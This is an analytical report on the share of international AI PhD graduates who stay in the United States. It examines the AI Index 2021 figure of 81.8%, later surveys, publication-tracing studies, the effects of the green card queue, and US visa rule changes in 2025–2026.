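# How Many International AI PhD Graduates Stay in the United States: The AI Index 2021 Figure and Later Evidence

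## What did the AI Index 2021 report, and how was the figure made?

The AI Index is a yearly collection of statistics about artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A steering committee of academics and people from industry leads it, and its intended readers are policymakers, journalists, executives and researchers. The 2021 edition reported that 81.8% of international students who finished an AI PhD in the United States in 2019 stayed in the country to work. International students earn most new AI PhDs in North America, so the American supply of AI researchers depends heavily on how many of them stay, and for how long.

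The usual measure is the stay rate, the share of international graduates of US universities who live or work in the US at a stated time after the degree. International graduates are those who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents when they received the degree. The time matters because the legal basis for staying changes. Foreign students normally come on a student visa, and after graduating they can work on that visa under Optional Practical Training (OPT), for up to three years in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Staying longer usually requires an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled employees, which an employer has to sponsor. Staying permanently requires a green card, which US law limits per year and per country of origin.

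The AI Index figure of 81.8% comes from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA), a body of North American computing departments and laboratories, sends each year to departments that grant doctorates in computing. This report also uses two government surveys from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). The Survey of Earned Doctorates (SED) is a yearly census of new research doctorates that goes back to 1957; NCSES's *U.S. doctorate awards* reports 55,703 for 2019. The SED records graduates' plans, which yield an intention-to-stay rate, and NCSES separately counts those who already have a definite job or postdoctoral post in the US. The Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR) goes every two years to a sample drawn from the SED, and people stay eligible until they reach 76, according to NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients, 2019* (2021).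 The official stay rates in NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators* come from the SDR and describe where people live about five and about ten years after the degree, much later than the moment the 81.8% describes.

### The 81.8% and the missing tenth

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), 81.8% of the international students who earned AI doctorates in the US in 2019 stayed for employment, 8.6% took jobs abroad, and the outcomes of the other 9.6% were unknown. Among international graduates of all known computing specialties, 77.9% stayed and 10.4% took jobs abroad, which leaves 11.7% with unknown outcomes.

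The headline percentage includes the unknowns in the denominator, which has the same effect as counting them all as leavers, so 81.8% is the lowest the true share can be for this group. If all the unknowns stayed, the share was 81.8 + 9.6 = 91.4%. Excluding them gives 81.8 / (81.8 + 8.6) = 90.5%, close to the roughly 90% whom Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found taking a first job in the US.

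The 90.5% figure is accurate only if the graduates whom departments lost track of stayed about as often as the others. They may have stayed less often, because graduates who stay on OPT still hold a student visa and have to report their employer, which makes them less likely to drop out of a university's records. The best guess is therefore a little under 90%, though the survey has no data to confirm this.

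The table shows the same calculation for all computing specialties and for the next year's AI graduates, using data from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022).

| International PhD graduates in the US | AI, 2019 | All known specialties, 2019 | AI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job in the US | 81.8% | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Job abroad | 8.6% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Unknown | 9.6% | 11.7% | 11.8% |
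| Possible range of the true share staying | 81.8–91.4% | 77.9–89.6% | 74.2–86.0% |
| Share staying among those located | 90.5% | 88.2% | 84.1% |

AI graduates appeared 3.9 percentage points more likely to stay than international computing graduates in general, but the gap is 2.3 points among those whom departments could locate. Around two fifths of the apparent difference therefore arose because departments lost track of a larger share of graduates outside AI. The comparison group also includes the AI graduates, who probably make up about a fifth of it, so the gap between AI and the other specialties alone is somewhat wider, perhaps three points. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the two possible ranges for 2019 overlap almost entirely.

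### Who answered, and about whom

Betsy Bizot and Stu Zweben of the Computing Research Association (CRA) explain in an appendix to the Stanford HAI chapter that departments, rather than the graduates themselves, report each new PhD's specialty and type of employment. The CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* describes the current procedure, in which each department names a "data liaison" who forwards the sections of the form to colleagues. The accuracy of each entry therefore depends on what the department knows about its former students.

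The 2019 graduates finished in the 2018–19 academic year, and departments replied between autumn 2019 and early February 2020. The replies therefore came about three months to a year and a half after graduates received their degrees, within the three years of OPT. A graduate could be counted in the 81.8% without ever having applied for an H-1B or a green card.

The Computing Research Association's *May 2020 CRN* (2020), the newsletter issue with the full 2019 results, lists replies from 181 of 278 departments, or 65%. The response rate was higher among US computer science departments, at 77%. The departments that replied had awarded 1,860 doctorates in total and did not know the employment of 26.8% of those graduates.

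That is far more than the 9.6% or 11.7% in the AI Index, probably because the AI Index figures cover only graduates with "known specialties". Departments gave no specialty for about one graduate in five, and a department that cannot name a graduate's field seldom knows the graduate's job either. For a later round, *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) lists 545 PhDs without a specialty, and the type of employment is unknown for 406 of them. AI and machine learning also had 545 graduates that year, and the type of employment is unknown for only 48. Some of the unclassified graduates of 2019 must have worked on AI. The range from 81.8% to 91.4% excludes them, along with the graduates of every department that did not reply.

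"AI" also has a narrow meaning here. The Taulbee form has 20 specialties, and Stanford HAI treats two of them as AI-related, "artificial intelligence/machine learning" and "robotics/vision", but its job figures for AI PhDs use only the first. The Computing Research Association table lists 274 AI and machine learning graduates with known jobs, including 180 (65.7%) in North American industry and 65 (23.7%) in North American academia. These percentages exactly match the AI Index's figures for "new AI PhDs". If the stay rate follows the same definition, as seems almost certain, it excludes doctorates in computer vision. It also excludes machine learning doctorates from statistics departments, because the survey goes only to departments of computer science, computer engineering and information.

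Stanford HAI did not publish the number of people behind the 81.8%, but it can be estimated at about 200. AI and machine learning accounted for nearly 17% of the 1,860 doctorates, or a little over 300 people, and about 64% of those were international. Among group sizes between 100 and 240, only 187, 198 and 209 can produce the rounded figures of 81.8%, 8.6% and 9.6% together. In a group of 198, for example, 162 graduates stayed, 17 left and 19 were unaccounted for. One person changes the result by about half a percentage point, so the decimal is unreliable.

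### The headline changes its scope

In its list of highlights, Stanford HAI reported that international students made up 64.3% of new AI PhDs "in North America" and that, "among foreign graduates", 81.8% stayed in the United States. The 64.3% covers the US and Canada together, while the 81.8% covers only graduates of US universities. The body of the chapter specifies this with the words "in the United States specifically", but the highlights and the Stanford HAI web page for the 2021 edition do not, so a reader could easily take the second percentage as a share of the first group.

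The slip makes little practical difference, since Canadian departments awarded only 81 of the 1,860 doctorates. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that 53% of new AI PhDs were foreigners who stayed in the US, but because of the slip, that figure is not a share of any group that anyone measured.

The limits of coverage matter more. The survey records each graduate's outcome only once, so it misses people who left later because their OPT ran out, they failed to get an H-1B, or they took a professorship at home five years on. It also can't distinguish Chinese graduates from Indian or Iranian ones, because the Taulbee demographic tables put all "nonresident aliens", the survey's term for international students, on a single line without country of origin.

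The 81.8% figure covers only doctorates. In 2018–19 the same departments awarded nonresident aliens 991 doctorates and 10,800 master's degrees, about eleven times as many. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, analysed the National Survey of College Graduates and found that 41% of international students who graduated between 2012 and 2020, in any subject and at any level from bachelor's to doctorate, still lived in the US in 2021. His figure also differs from the AI Index's in field and time since the degree, so the gap between the two doesn't measure the effect of having a doctorate. But it does show that the 81.8% figure can't be used for foreign students in general.

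### Later editions and later surveys

The two AI Index editions that followed contain only one direct comparison, a drop to 74.2% for the 2020 graduates. Among graduates whose location was known to their departments, the share staying fell from 90.5% to 84.1%. The text of the 2022 edition describes the 14.0% who went abroad as a share of all new AI PhDs, but the chart shows it as a share of new international AI PhDs in the US, the same basis as the 8.6% for 2019.

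The CRA collected the data for that class in autumn 2020, during the first year of the pandemic, when consulates had cut back visa services and many employers had frozen hiring. A temporary shock is the obvious explanation for the fall, though the survey did not ask for reasons. Because each class had fewer than 200 people, a fall of six points is also just within the usual margin for chance. The possible ranges for the two years overlap between 81.8% and 86.0%, so there was no fall at all if nearly all the missing graduates of 2019 had left and nearly all those of 2020 had stayed. That would be a strange coincidence, so some decline probably did happen, but its size is uncertain.

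In its section on university education, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) does not update the figure. It gives the international share of computer science PhDs (68.6% in 2021) and the shares of AI PhDs who went into industry, academia and government, but not where the international graduates went.

More recent figures are available only from the Taulbee reports, whose job tables combine international and American graduates and count the US and Canada together. Siek and Batten place 463 of the 545 AI and machine learning graduates of 2023–24 in the US or Canada and 24 elsewhere, leaving 58 with no location. Of those with a known location, 5% had left the two countries. The same calculation gives 7% for 2019 and about 13% for 2020, so 2020 looks like a spike rather than the start of a trend.

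An estimated 92% of the 2023–24 international AI PhD graduates whose location was known stayed in North America, and about 8% left. This rough estimate assumes that all 24 graduates who left were international, and that AI had the same international share as computing doctorates overall, which was 64.3% that year (coincidentally the same number as in the 2021 AI Index). Only half the departments replied to the survey, but the estimate is in line with 2019.

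The newest round of the Computing Research Association (CRA) survey covers degrees from 2024–25, and none of the main findings in its doctoral chapter concerns where international graduates settle. Comparisons with earlier totals need care because fewer departments responded. CRA cut the number of departments it invited from 314 to 226, so responses fell from 157 to 141 even though the response rate rose from 50% to 62%. To avoid the effect of such changes, CRA now bases its doctoral trends on 63 departments that supplied degree and enrollment data every year from 2020 to 2025.

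In that fixed group, the number of new computer science doctorates reached a record 1,351 in 2025, while the intake of new doctoral students fell 15% in a year. International applications still rose, from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. Total enrollment fell most among master's students, by roughly 26%. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems as one likely cause, along with smaller intakes and the graduation of the large classes that entered in 2021 and 2022.

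## How many are still in the US five to fifteen years later?

The earliest evidence on AI graduates' later careers comes from *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which CSET published in December 2019, before the AI Index figure appeared. It studied 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at US universities. About 90% of the international graduates took a first job in the US, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Most of those who left went to American allies and partners such as the UK, Canada, Singapore and South Korea. Fewer than 20% of those who left went to China, so probably fewer than 4% of all the international graduates moved there within five years.

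Remco Zwetsloot, who led the study, wrote on the political science site Good Authority that the class of 2018 was about as likely as the class of 2014 to start work in the US. He also put the five-year stay rate of Chinese graduates above 90%.

Caroline Fry and Britta Glennon later reused the data in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (2025). They report that CSET searched the full text of ProQuest dissertations for phrases such as "random forest" and "autonomous vehicles", then removed false hits. The 1,757 people in their sample graduated between 2014 and 2018 from the 20 highest-ranked US universities for AI. CSET recorded each person's employers, job titles and dates from publicly available career histories. CSET's definition of AI is wider than the Taulbee Survey's because it depends on the dissertation rather than the department. Over 40% of the sample came from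 engineering departments.

The coverage stops at five years because only the class of 2014 had been out of university that long when the study appeared. The "more than 80%" must therefore depend mainly on that class, a fraction of the 2,000. The sample also leaves out graduates of universities below the top 20 and those without a public career history. The study could easily miss a graduate who went home and kept no English-language profile, which would make the stay rate look too high.

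### The 2017 snapshot

The main source for longer periods is the government's Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR), which covers all the sciences and has no separate category for AI. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) used the 2017 round, which went to 124,580 people, about 11% of those eligible. It estimated that 77% of the roughly 178,000 international students who earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were living in the US in February 2017. The rate outside STEM was 55%.

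Computer science and mathematics, the category closest to AI, had an overall stay rate of 76%. The rate was 68% for 2000–2003 graduates, 77% for 2004–2007, 75% for 2008–2011 and 82% for 2012–2015.

The figures in that row describe four different groups of people on a single date, so the drop from 82% after a few years to 68% after about fifteen doesn't necessarily mean that graduates kept leaving over that time. The oldest group may also have had 82% still in the US after a few years and lost more members later, or more of its members may have left straight after graduating.

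The yearly figures for all STEM fields suggest that early departures affected how many graduates stayed long term. In 2017, 79% of the class of 2000 were still in the country, but only 65% of the class of 2003 were, even though they had had three fewer years to leave. The class of 2003 graduated during the slump after the dot-com crash. Corrigan and colleagues note that graduates left at higher rates then, and again after the recession of the late 2000s.

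The same researchers had first analysed the 2019 round of the SDR. They set it aside after the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency to which NCSES belongs, warned that graduates living abroad had replied less often than those in the US. When people who left are less likely to reply, a survey overstates how many stayed, and the problem is worst for single countries because their samples are small. The 2019 data also gave an overall stay rate of about 77%, but that is only mildly reassuring, because this bias could hide a real fall. NCSES leaves 2019 out of its trend line in *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* (2026).

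### How nationality makes the average

The 77% combines groups that behave very differently. About 90% of the 55,000 Chinese graduates were still in the US, along with 87% of the 28,000 Indian graduates and 66% of the roughly 95,000 from everywhere else:

(55,000 × 0.90 + 28,000 × 0.87 + 95,000 × 0.66) / 178,000 ≈ 0.77

If half as many Chinese and Indian students had enrolled and everyone had made the same choices as before, the average stay rate would have dropped to 73%. A fall in the overall rate is therefore weak evidence that graduates have become more likely to leave, unless we know which countries the students came from.

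The effect can also hide a decline. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) reports that the share of Chinese STEM graduates who planned to stay fell from 95% to 87% between 2000–2005 and 2012–2017. Over the same period, the number of Chinese graduates rose from 2,740 to 4,646 a year. Because 87% is still well above the average, the additional Chinese graduates kept the overall rate up while their own rate fell.

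Nationality also seems to affect when people leave. In the 2017 snapshot, the stay rate for Chinese graduates was between 85% and 96% for every pair of graduation years back to 2000, with no steady decline among the older classes. For graduates from countries other than China and India, it was 76% for the classes of 2014–2015 and 54% for those of 2002–2003. Corrigan and colleagues infer that Chinese and Indian graduates who leave mostly do so immediately, whereas others leave gradually over the years. This inference needs the same caution as any other drawn from a snapshot, and the next usable survey is evidence against it for Indian graduates.

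### The 2023 survey

NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) gives a five-year stay rate from the 2023 Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR). Of the 44,450 people on temporary visas who earned science and engineering doctorates from 2017 to 2019, 73% were living in the US in 2023. The rate was 83% for Chinese graduates, 86% for Indians and 50% for South Koreans.

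NCSES's rate of 73% is lower than CSET's 77% because NCSES includes the social sciences, where only 49% stayed, and CSET left them out. Without the social sciences, the five-year rate is 77%, based on the field totals in NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026). The STEM classes of 2011 and 2012, which were about five years past the degree in the 2017 snapshot, had rates of 77% and 78%. On this evidence, five-year retention hardly changed.

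The 2026 table in *Science and Engineering Indicators* also gives a ten-year rate, which is 68% for the 42,250 graduates of 2012–2014, or about 70% without the social sciences. In computer and mathematical sciences, 75% of 6,550 graduates were in the US after five years and 76% of 5,350 after ten. The ten-year rate can be higher because it covers earlier graduates. Ten-year rates were lower in engineering (71%) and the physical sciences (65%). O'Brien, using a different government survey, also puts long-term retention at about three quarters for PhDs in general.

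The 2017 and 2023 surveys both include the classes of 2012–2014, so comparing them comes close to following the same people. About 80% of these STEM graduates were in the US in February 2017, according to CSET's yearly counts, and about 70% were in February 2023, according to NCSES's. CSET's group is somewhat larger, so differences in definition may explain part of the ten-point drop.

Chinese graduates account for little of the decline. Their stay rate was at least 86% in 2017 and 85% in 2023. The rate for Indian graduates fell from at least 86% in 2017 to 75% in 2023, which doesn't fit the idea that Indians who leave do so right away. Corrigan and colleagues had thought Indian departures would probably rise in this way if the long queue for green cards persisted.

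Nobody can yet measure a five-year rate for people who graduated after 2021, so the best evidence for them is what they planned. Zwetsloot and colleagues used an SED question about where graduates intend to live in the following year, which about 92% of respondents answer. In 2017, 87% of international computer science graduates intended to stay, the highest share of the seven fields they compared. Among Chinese computer science graduates, the share was nearly 95% in 2016–2017 and 90% in incomplete data for 2018.

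Zwetsloot and colleagues say that graduates' plans correlate strongly with where they end up. That holds for how countries rank, but not always for the share of graduates who stay. Among STEM graduates of 2012–2017, 87% of Chinese and 95% of Iranians planned to stay, and NCSES found 85% and 96% of the 2012–2014 graduates from those countries in the US about ten years after the degree. Among South Koreans, 75% planned to stay, but only 45% were in the US about ten years later. For Turkish graduates, the figures are 74% and 50%. The NCSES figures include social scientists, who leave more often, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

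Of the science and engineering PhD graduates on temporary visas who finished in 2020–2023, 76.3% planned to stay in the US, up from 75.0% in 2016–2019, according to NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas to stay* (2026). The share with a definite job or other commitment in the US rose from 49.5% to 56.8%.

### Tracing scientists through their publications

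*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids non-response by working out where scientists live from the addresses on their papers. The study took about 800,000 STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 and matched the names on them to papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Because many scientists share a name, a neural network judged each match by comparing the text of the dissertation with the paper and by looking at citations and co-authorship with the thesis advisor. The researchers trained the network on ORCID, a public registry in which scientists list their own papers and jobs.

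The team counted a scientist as having left once their papers with foreign addresses outnumbered those with US addresses for two years in a row. They kept only the 528,434 graduates with at least five matched papers, because shorter records couldn't reliably show moves. They then checked the rule against job histories in ORCID. About 85% of the people it marked as leavers had really left, and it identified about 80% of all real leavers. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since the rule marks about 94 people as leavers for every 100 who really left (0.805 / 0.854).

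By this method, about 10% of scientists leave the US within five years of the doctorate, 20% within ten and 25% within fifteen. (The caption to the paper's main chart gives the five-year figure as 12%.) Among people whose dissertations involved AI, as classified by a language model, between 20% and 30% leave within fifteen years. That range is for people who graduated in 2000–2009 and started their careers before deep learning created most of today's industry jobs in AI.

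These percentages cover everyone who earned a doctorate and kept publishing, including US citizens, so they can't be compared directly with the survey rates. Because dissertation records don't include citizenship, the team compared the share of graduates who left with the share of each class who were foreign, which has been between 40% and 45% since the early 1990s. The share who left is about a quarter of the foreign share after five years and about half after fifteen. If nearly all of those who left were foreign, about half of the foreign scientists who keep publishing leave within fifteen years.

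The publication data and the surveys agree well at five years. A quarter of graduates had left according to the publication data, compared with 23% of the 2017–2019 STEM graduates in the SDR. The sources disagree at roughly fifteen years, when about half had left according to the publication data but only 27% of the 2000–2003 graduates had left in CSET's snapshot.

Part of the gap exists because some of the people who leave are American. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that about 4% of domestic STEM graduates planned to live abroad in the year after their degree. About 10 of every 100 graduates leave within five years. Domestic graduates are a little over half of the total, so about two of those 10 could be American. If Americans are also a fifth of those who leave within fifteen years, the estimated share of foreign scientists who leave falls from 50% to 40%.

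People who leave and later return may also help explain why the two methods agree at five years but not at fifteen. As Shvadron and colleagues describe their rule, it records departures but not returns. Someone who spent three years at a laboratory in Zurich and then came back would count as having left in their data but as a US resident in the SDR. More people will have left and returned by fifteen years than by five.

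Publication data can also overstate how many graduates leave, because they miss people who stop publishing. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers, which found that those who move to industry publish less. American-trained doctorate holders are more likely to work in industry if they stay in the US. NORC (2019), which runs the SDR for the government, found that 65% of employed doctorate holders abroad worked at an educational institution, compared with 43% of those in the US. If only people in education kept publishing, a true leaving rate of 27% would look like 36% in publication data.

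The distortion is probably smaller in AI, at least for recent classes. The search for papers begins five years before graduation, and Fry and Glennon found that graduates from China, India and other lower- and middle-income Asian countries had published an average of 8.3 papers before graduating. Many of those who went straight to Google would therefore pass the five-paper test and count as stayers. But someone who joined a company in Beijing and never published again would also count as a stayer, which would overstate the stay rate.

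Only about 65% of people reply to the SDR, and those abroad reply less often. NCSES weights the answers, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between the leavers who reply and those who don't. The real share who had left after fifteen years is therefore probably above 27%.

With these adjustments, the fifteen-year figures are close, at 36% and 40%. But the adjustments are too crude to settle the matter, because they would also separate the five-year figures, which already agree, to about 31% and 20%. The survey is still the better guide to international graduates as a whole, and "half" better describes those who go on publishing.

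The conflict is milder for AI in any case. If about 60% of AI graduates were foreign, roughly the share in computer science and engineering in 2017, then 20% to 30% of all graduates leaving would mean that a third to a half of the foreign graduates left. In CSET's snapshot, 32% of the foreign computer science and mathematics graduates from 2000–2003 had left, as had 23% of those from 2004–2007.

The table sets out the main estimates as shares remaining in the US.

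| Source | Population | Time since degree | Method | Share in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | International computer science PhDs, 2017 | Around graduation | Stated plans (SED) | 87% intend to stay |
| CSET, 2019 study | International AI PhDs, mostly 2014–2018 | First job; five years | Public career histories | About 90%; over 80% |
| Corrigan and colleagues | International STEM PhDs, 2000–2015 | About 2 to 17 years | 2017 SDR | 77% (computer science and mathematics 76%) |
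| NCSES | Science and engineering PhDs on temporary visas, 2017–2019 | About 5 years | 2023 SDR | 73% (computer and mathematical sciences 75%) |
| NCSES | Science and engineering PhDs on temporary visas, 2012–2014 | About 10 years | 2023 SDR | 68% (computer and mathematical sciences 76%) |
| Shvadron and colleagues | All STEM PhDs with at least five papers, citizens included | 5, 10 and 15 years | Addresses on publications | About 90%, 80% and 75% (AI after 15 years: 70–80%) |
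| Estimate from Shvadron and colleagues | Foreign STEM PhDs who keep publishing, if nearly all leavers are foreign | 5 and 15 years | Leavers divided by foreign share | About 75% and 50% |

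## What makes graduates stay or leave?

The most direct evidence on why AI graduates stay or leave comes from a survey that CSET ran between November 2019 and January 2020, reported in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020). CSET sent the survey to 2,325 people with AI doctorates from the 20 top-ranked US programs, most of whom graduated in 2014–2018. Only 254 people (11%) completed it, of whom 211 worked in the US and 43 abroad. The survey included US citizens, who made up 58% of respondents.

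Most graduates who stayed said location was one of their main considerations when choosing a job. Many also named their research interests and interesting technical problems. Those who left named family and friends more often, and technical problems or room for growth less often. When CSET asked those who left to rate possible reasons for going, 60% rated job opportunities abroad as extremely relevant, 57% family obligations and 33% the US immigration system. In their own words, half mentioned family, 35% attractive research openings abroad, 23% immigration and 15% poor opportunities in the US.

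These figures probably understate how much immigration rules matter to foreign graduates, because about a quarter of the 43 graduates who left were US citizens (CSET's totals imply 10 to 12, though it doesn't give the number). If none of those Americans cited immigration, over 40% of the foreign graduates who left called it extremely relevant, and about three quarters or more called it at least somewhat relevant. With so few people, one answer changes these shares by about three percentage points.

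Immigration problems were also common among people who stayed. Of 69 non-citizens working in the US, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and more than three quarters of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. For 44% of those with difficulties, the trouble involved a visa for a spouse or relative, so "family" and "immigration" partly overlap as reasons.

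The survey also underrepresented some graduates who left. People working in China made up 17% of the graduates whose email addresses CSET could not find, but only 1% of those whose addresses it found. Academics were overrepresented, at 54% of respondents compared with 34% in CSET's career data. The answers therefore provide little evidence about graduates who took industry jobs in China.

### The job market

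A foreign graduate usually needs an employer to stay. Under the existing rules, described in the Department of Homeland Security's proposal *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay* (2025), students have 60 days to leave after their course or practical training ends. A foreigner who graduates into a hiring freeze may therefore have to go home, while an American can wait for it to pass.

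The dip in stay rates among people who graduated after the dot-com crash fits this account. But after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government also tightened its supervision of foreign students and built a national database to track them. We can't tell how much of the dip came from the job market and how much from the tighter supervision.

The evidence from the late-2000s recession is weaker. CSET found that departures rose after it, but *Immigration Policy and Stay Rates of STEM PhDs* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2018) reports a five-year stay rate of 69.5% in the survey of February 2010, 71.5% in October 2013 and 66.2% in February 2015. The first figure covers people who graduated between March 2004 and January 2007. If the later figures cover periods of the same length, the 2013 group graduated between late 2007 and 2010, in the middle of the recession, yet had the highest stay rate.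 The rate fell among the graduates of roughly 2009 to 2011. A weak recovery could explain that, but so could the growing wait for green cards, which Kahn and MacGarvie set out to study.

### The green card queue

US law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including 40,040 for EB-2, the category for people with advanced degrees. When demand exceeds supply, no country can receive more than 7% of the combined total of family and employment green cards, or about 25,620, however many of its citizens apply.

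Demand passed that threshold in September 2005, and the limit has applied to Indians and Chinese in EB-2 since that October. More of them apply each year than the limit allows, so a growing number wait in order of application. Equally qualified applicants from countries with few applicants wait much less or not at all. People in the queue have to stay with the employer that sponsored them and keep renewing a temporary visa such as the H-1B.

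A simple comparison of Indian and German graduates could not measure what this wait does, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Kahn and MacGarvie used the fact that the wait changed over time while a graduate's nationality did not. They took the 2010, 2013 and 2015 rounds of the SDR and linked them to the SED. This gave them 16,215 people who had earned STEM doctorates since 2001 on temporary visas and were employed when surveyed. In simplified form, their model is:

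Probability of being in the US = effect of graduation year + effect of being Indian or Chinese + effect of the wait at graduation + other factors

The first term accounts for whatever affected all nationalities in a given year, and the second for whatever always sets Indians and Chinese apart. The estimated effect of the wait therefore comes from comparing, for example, Chinese who graduated when the queue was two years long with those who graduated when it was five years long or did not exist, after allowing for changes among other nationalities. The other factors include the home country's income, research spending and scientific strength.

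For Chinese graduates, each year of waiting for permanent residency lowered the stay rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 12 points at the longest wait of around five years. For Indian graduates, waits of four or five years had no clear effect, but waits of more than five and a half years lowered the rate by 8.9 points. The published version, *The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs* (MacGarvie and Kahn, 2020), revised these estimates to 2.1 points a year for Chinese graduates and 10.6 points for Indian graduates with long waits.

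The main problem with this method is that China and India were growing quickly while the queues lengthened, so some graduates may have left for better prospects at home. When the researchers gave each country its own time trend, the effects shrank to 1.9 points a year for Chinese graduates and 6.2 points for Indians. They also checked whether the queue seemed to affect people it shouldn't, such as Chinese and Indians who already had green cards, and the conclusions held.

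Another check is CSET's 2017 snapshot, in which stay rates for Chinese graduates ranged from 85% to 96% across graduating classes. A 12-point effect would account for that whole range, so the true effect is more likely somewhat below 12 points than above.

The effect on international graduates as a whole is moderate. If all the Chinese and Indian graduates in that snapshot had faced the longest waits, the average stay rate would have been four to five percentage points lower than with no waits.

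The wait also affected graduates' plans, but only among Chinese graduates, for whom the share planning to stay fell by 1.1 percentage points for each year of delay. Indian graduates facing long waits were as likely as before to plan to stay, but more likely to leave. This may help explain why the stay rate for Indian graduates of 2012–2014 fell so much between the 2017 and 2023 surveys.

These results cover all STEM fields together, and the effect on AI graduates could be larger or smaller. Those with unusually good American job offers may accept a longer wait, but they can also find good offers in other countries.

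### Family, language and research at home

The same regressions identify other factors linked to staying, but these are only correlations, without the before-and-after comparison used for the queue. Graduates from countries where English is an official language were 12 percentage points more likely to stay. Married graduates were also more likely to stay, while graduates of highly ranked universities were neither more nor less likely to stay than others.

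Graduates were less likely to stay in the United States if their home country was strong in their field. Kahn and MacGarvie estimate that the stay rate is about 11 percentage points lower for a country whose papers in the graduate's field collect twice as many citations. National income made no difference once they accounted for scientific strength. What looks like attachment to home may therefore partly reflect the availability of good research jobs there.

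Funding from a foreign government lowered the stay rate by 33 percentage points, the largest effect in the study apart from graduates' own stated plans. Many students with this funding must return home under the terms of a scholarship or visa. However, only about 4% of foreign students have such funding, and they are most common in fields such as agriculture and economics.

### The visa rules of 2025 and 2026

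In July 2026, DHS issued a rule that would have ended "duration of status", which lets foreign students remain for as long as they are studying or in authorized practical training. According to DHS's *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule to End Foreign Student Visa Abuse* (2026), the government would instead admit students for the length of their program, up to four years. Anyone who needed longer would have to apply to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for an extension, with background checks and biometrics. The rule would also have cut the departure period from 60 days to 30.

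DHS mainly argued that students need more oversight. According to its 2025 proposal, admissions on student visas rose from about 260,000 in 1980–81 to over 1.6 million in 2023, while students rarely have to deal with an immigration officer once they are in the country. The department argued that this invites fraud, that some people had stayed for decades as students, and that most other temporary visas already have an end date. The law also requires students to have a home abroad that they don't intend to abandon. In the press release, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin described students' primary purpose as "completing their studies and returning home", but most international PhD graduates don't return home.

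Few doctoral students would have finished within one admission period. For *What an “absurd” new rule on student visas means for international PhDs*, Katz (2026) heard from 15 former international students. Only one had finished in four years, and the average was 6.3 years. In the rule's text, which Katz quotes, DHS denies any intent "to impose a rigid completion deadline". But graduates would have needed another extension to use OPT, according to *DHS Final Rule on Duration of Status Will Go Into Effect* (2026) by NAFSA, an association of international educators. The rule would thus have added a government decision just when graduates choose whether to stay.

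The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) four-year visa cap never took effect. *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (Connolly and Rose, 2026) reports that F. Dennis Saylor, a federal judge in Boston, blocked it the day before it was due to start and struck it down on November 16. Saylor found that DHS had not adequately explained how discretionary renewals after four years would help it find fraud. Duration of status therefore still applies, as does the older treatment of OPT. This matters for AI because 84% of the non-citizens working in the US in CSET's survey had used OPT at some point.

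The H-1B has changed more. It lasts three years with a possible three-year extension, and Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. On December 29, 2025, USCIS published a rule replacing the random lottery for these visas with a weighted one, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025). The weighting favors higher wages, which should help AI graduates whom companies hire at high salaries.

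A presidential proclamation also put a $100,000 fee on many H-1B petitions filed from September 21, 2025. The fee applies mainly to workers who are outside the US without a valid H-1B, according to USCIS guidance reproduced in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. *H-1B Program Update*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, confirms that people who change status inside the country are exempt, as are petitions outside the yearly cap. A graduate who moves from OPT to an H-1B without leaving the US would normally avoid the fee.

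Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for H-1B visas is lawful. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but a Massachusetts court ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, according to the American Institute of Physics. JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports that an appeals court kept the fee blocked in July. The president still extended the fee for another year in September.

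### Has the stay rate moved?

The share of new physics PhDs leaving the US has risen. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) uses AIP's yearly survey of where new doctorate holders live in the winter after the degree. Among non-citizens, about 29% of the 2024–25 graduates had left the US, up from about 16% the year before. This is the largest one-year rise in AIP's data, which go back to 1996–97. Among US citizens, the share was almost 12%, compared with about 9% and 5% in the two previous years.

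Mulvey writes that changes in science funding and visa policy "certainly" influenced the rise in departures, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Departures rose by 13 points among non-citizens and by about three among citizens. Visa rules can't explain much of the increase among citizens, so funding or the general climate for research probably contributed. The increase was roughly ten points larger among non-citizens. Funding could also explain some of that difference, if non-citizens find it harder to stay after losing a postdoctoral post.

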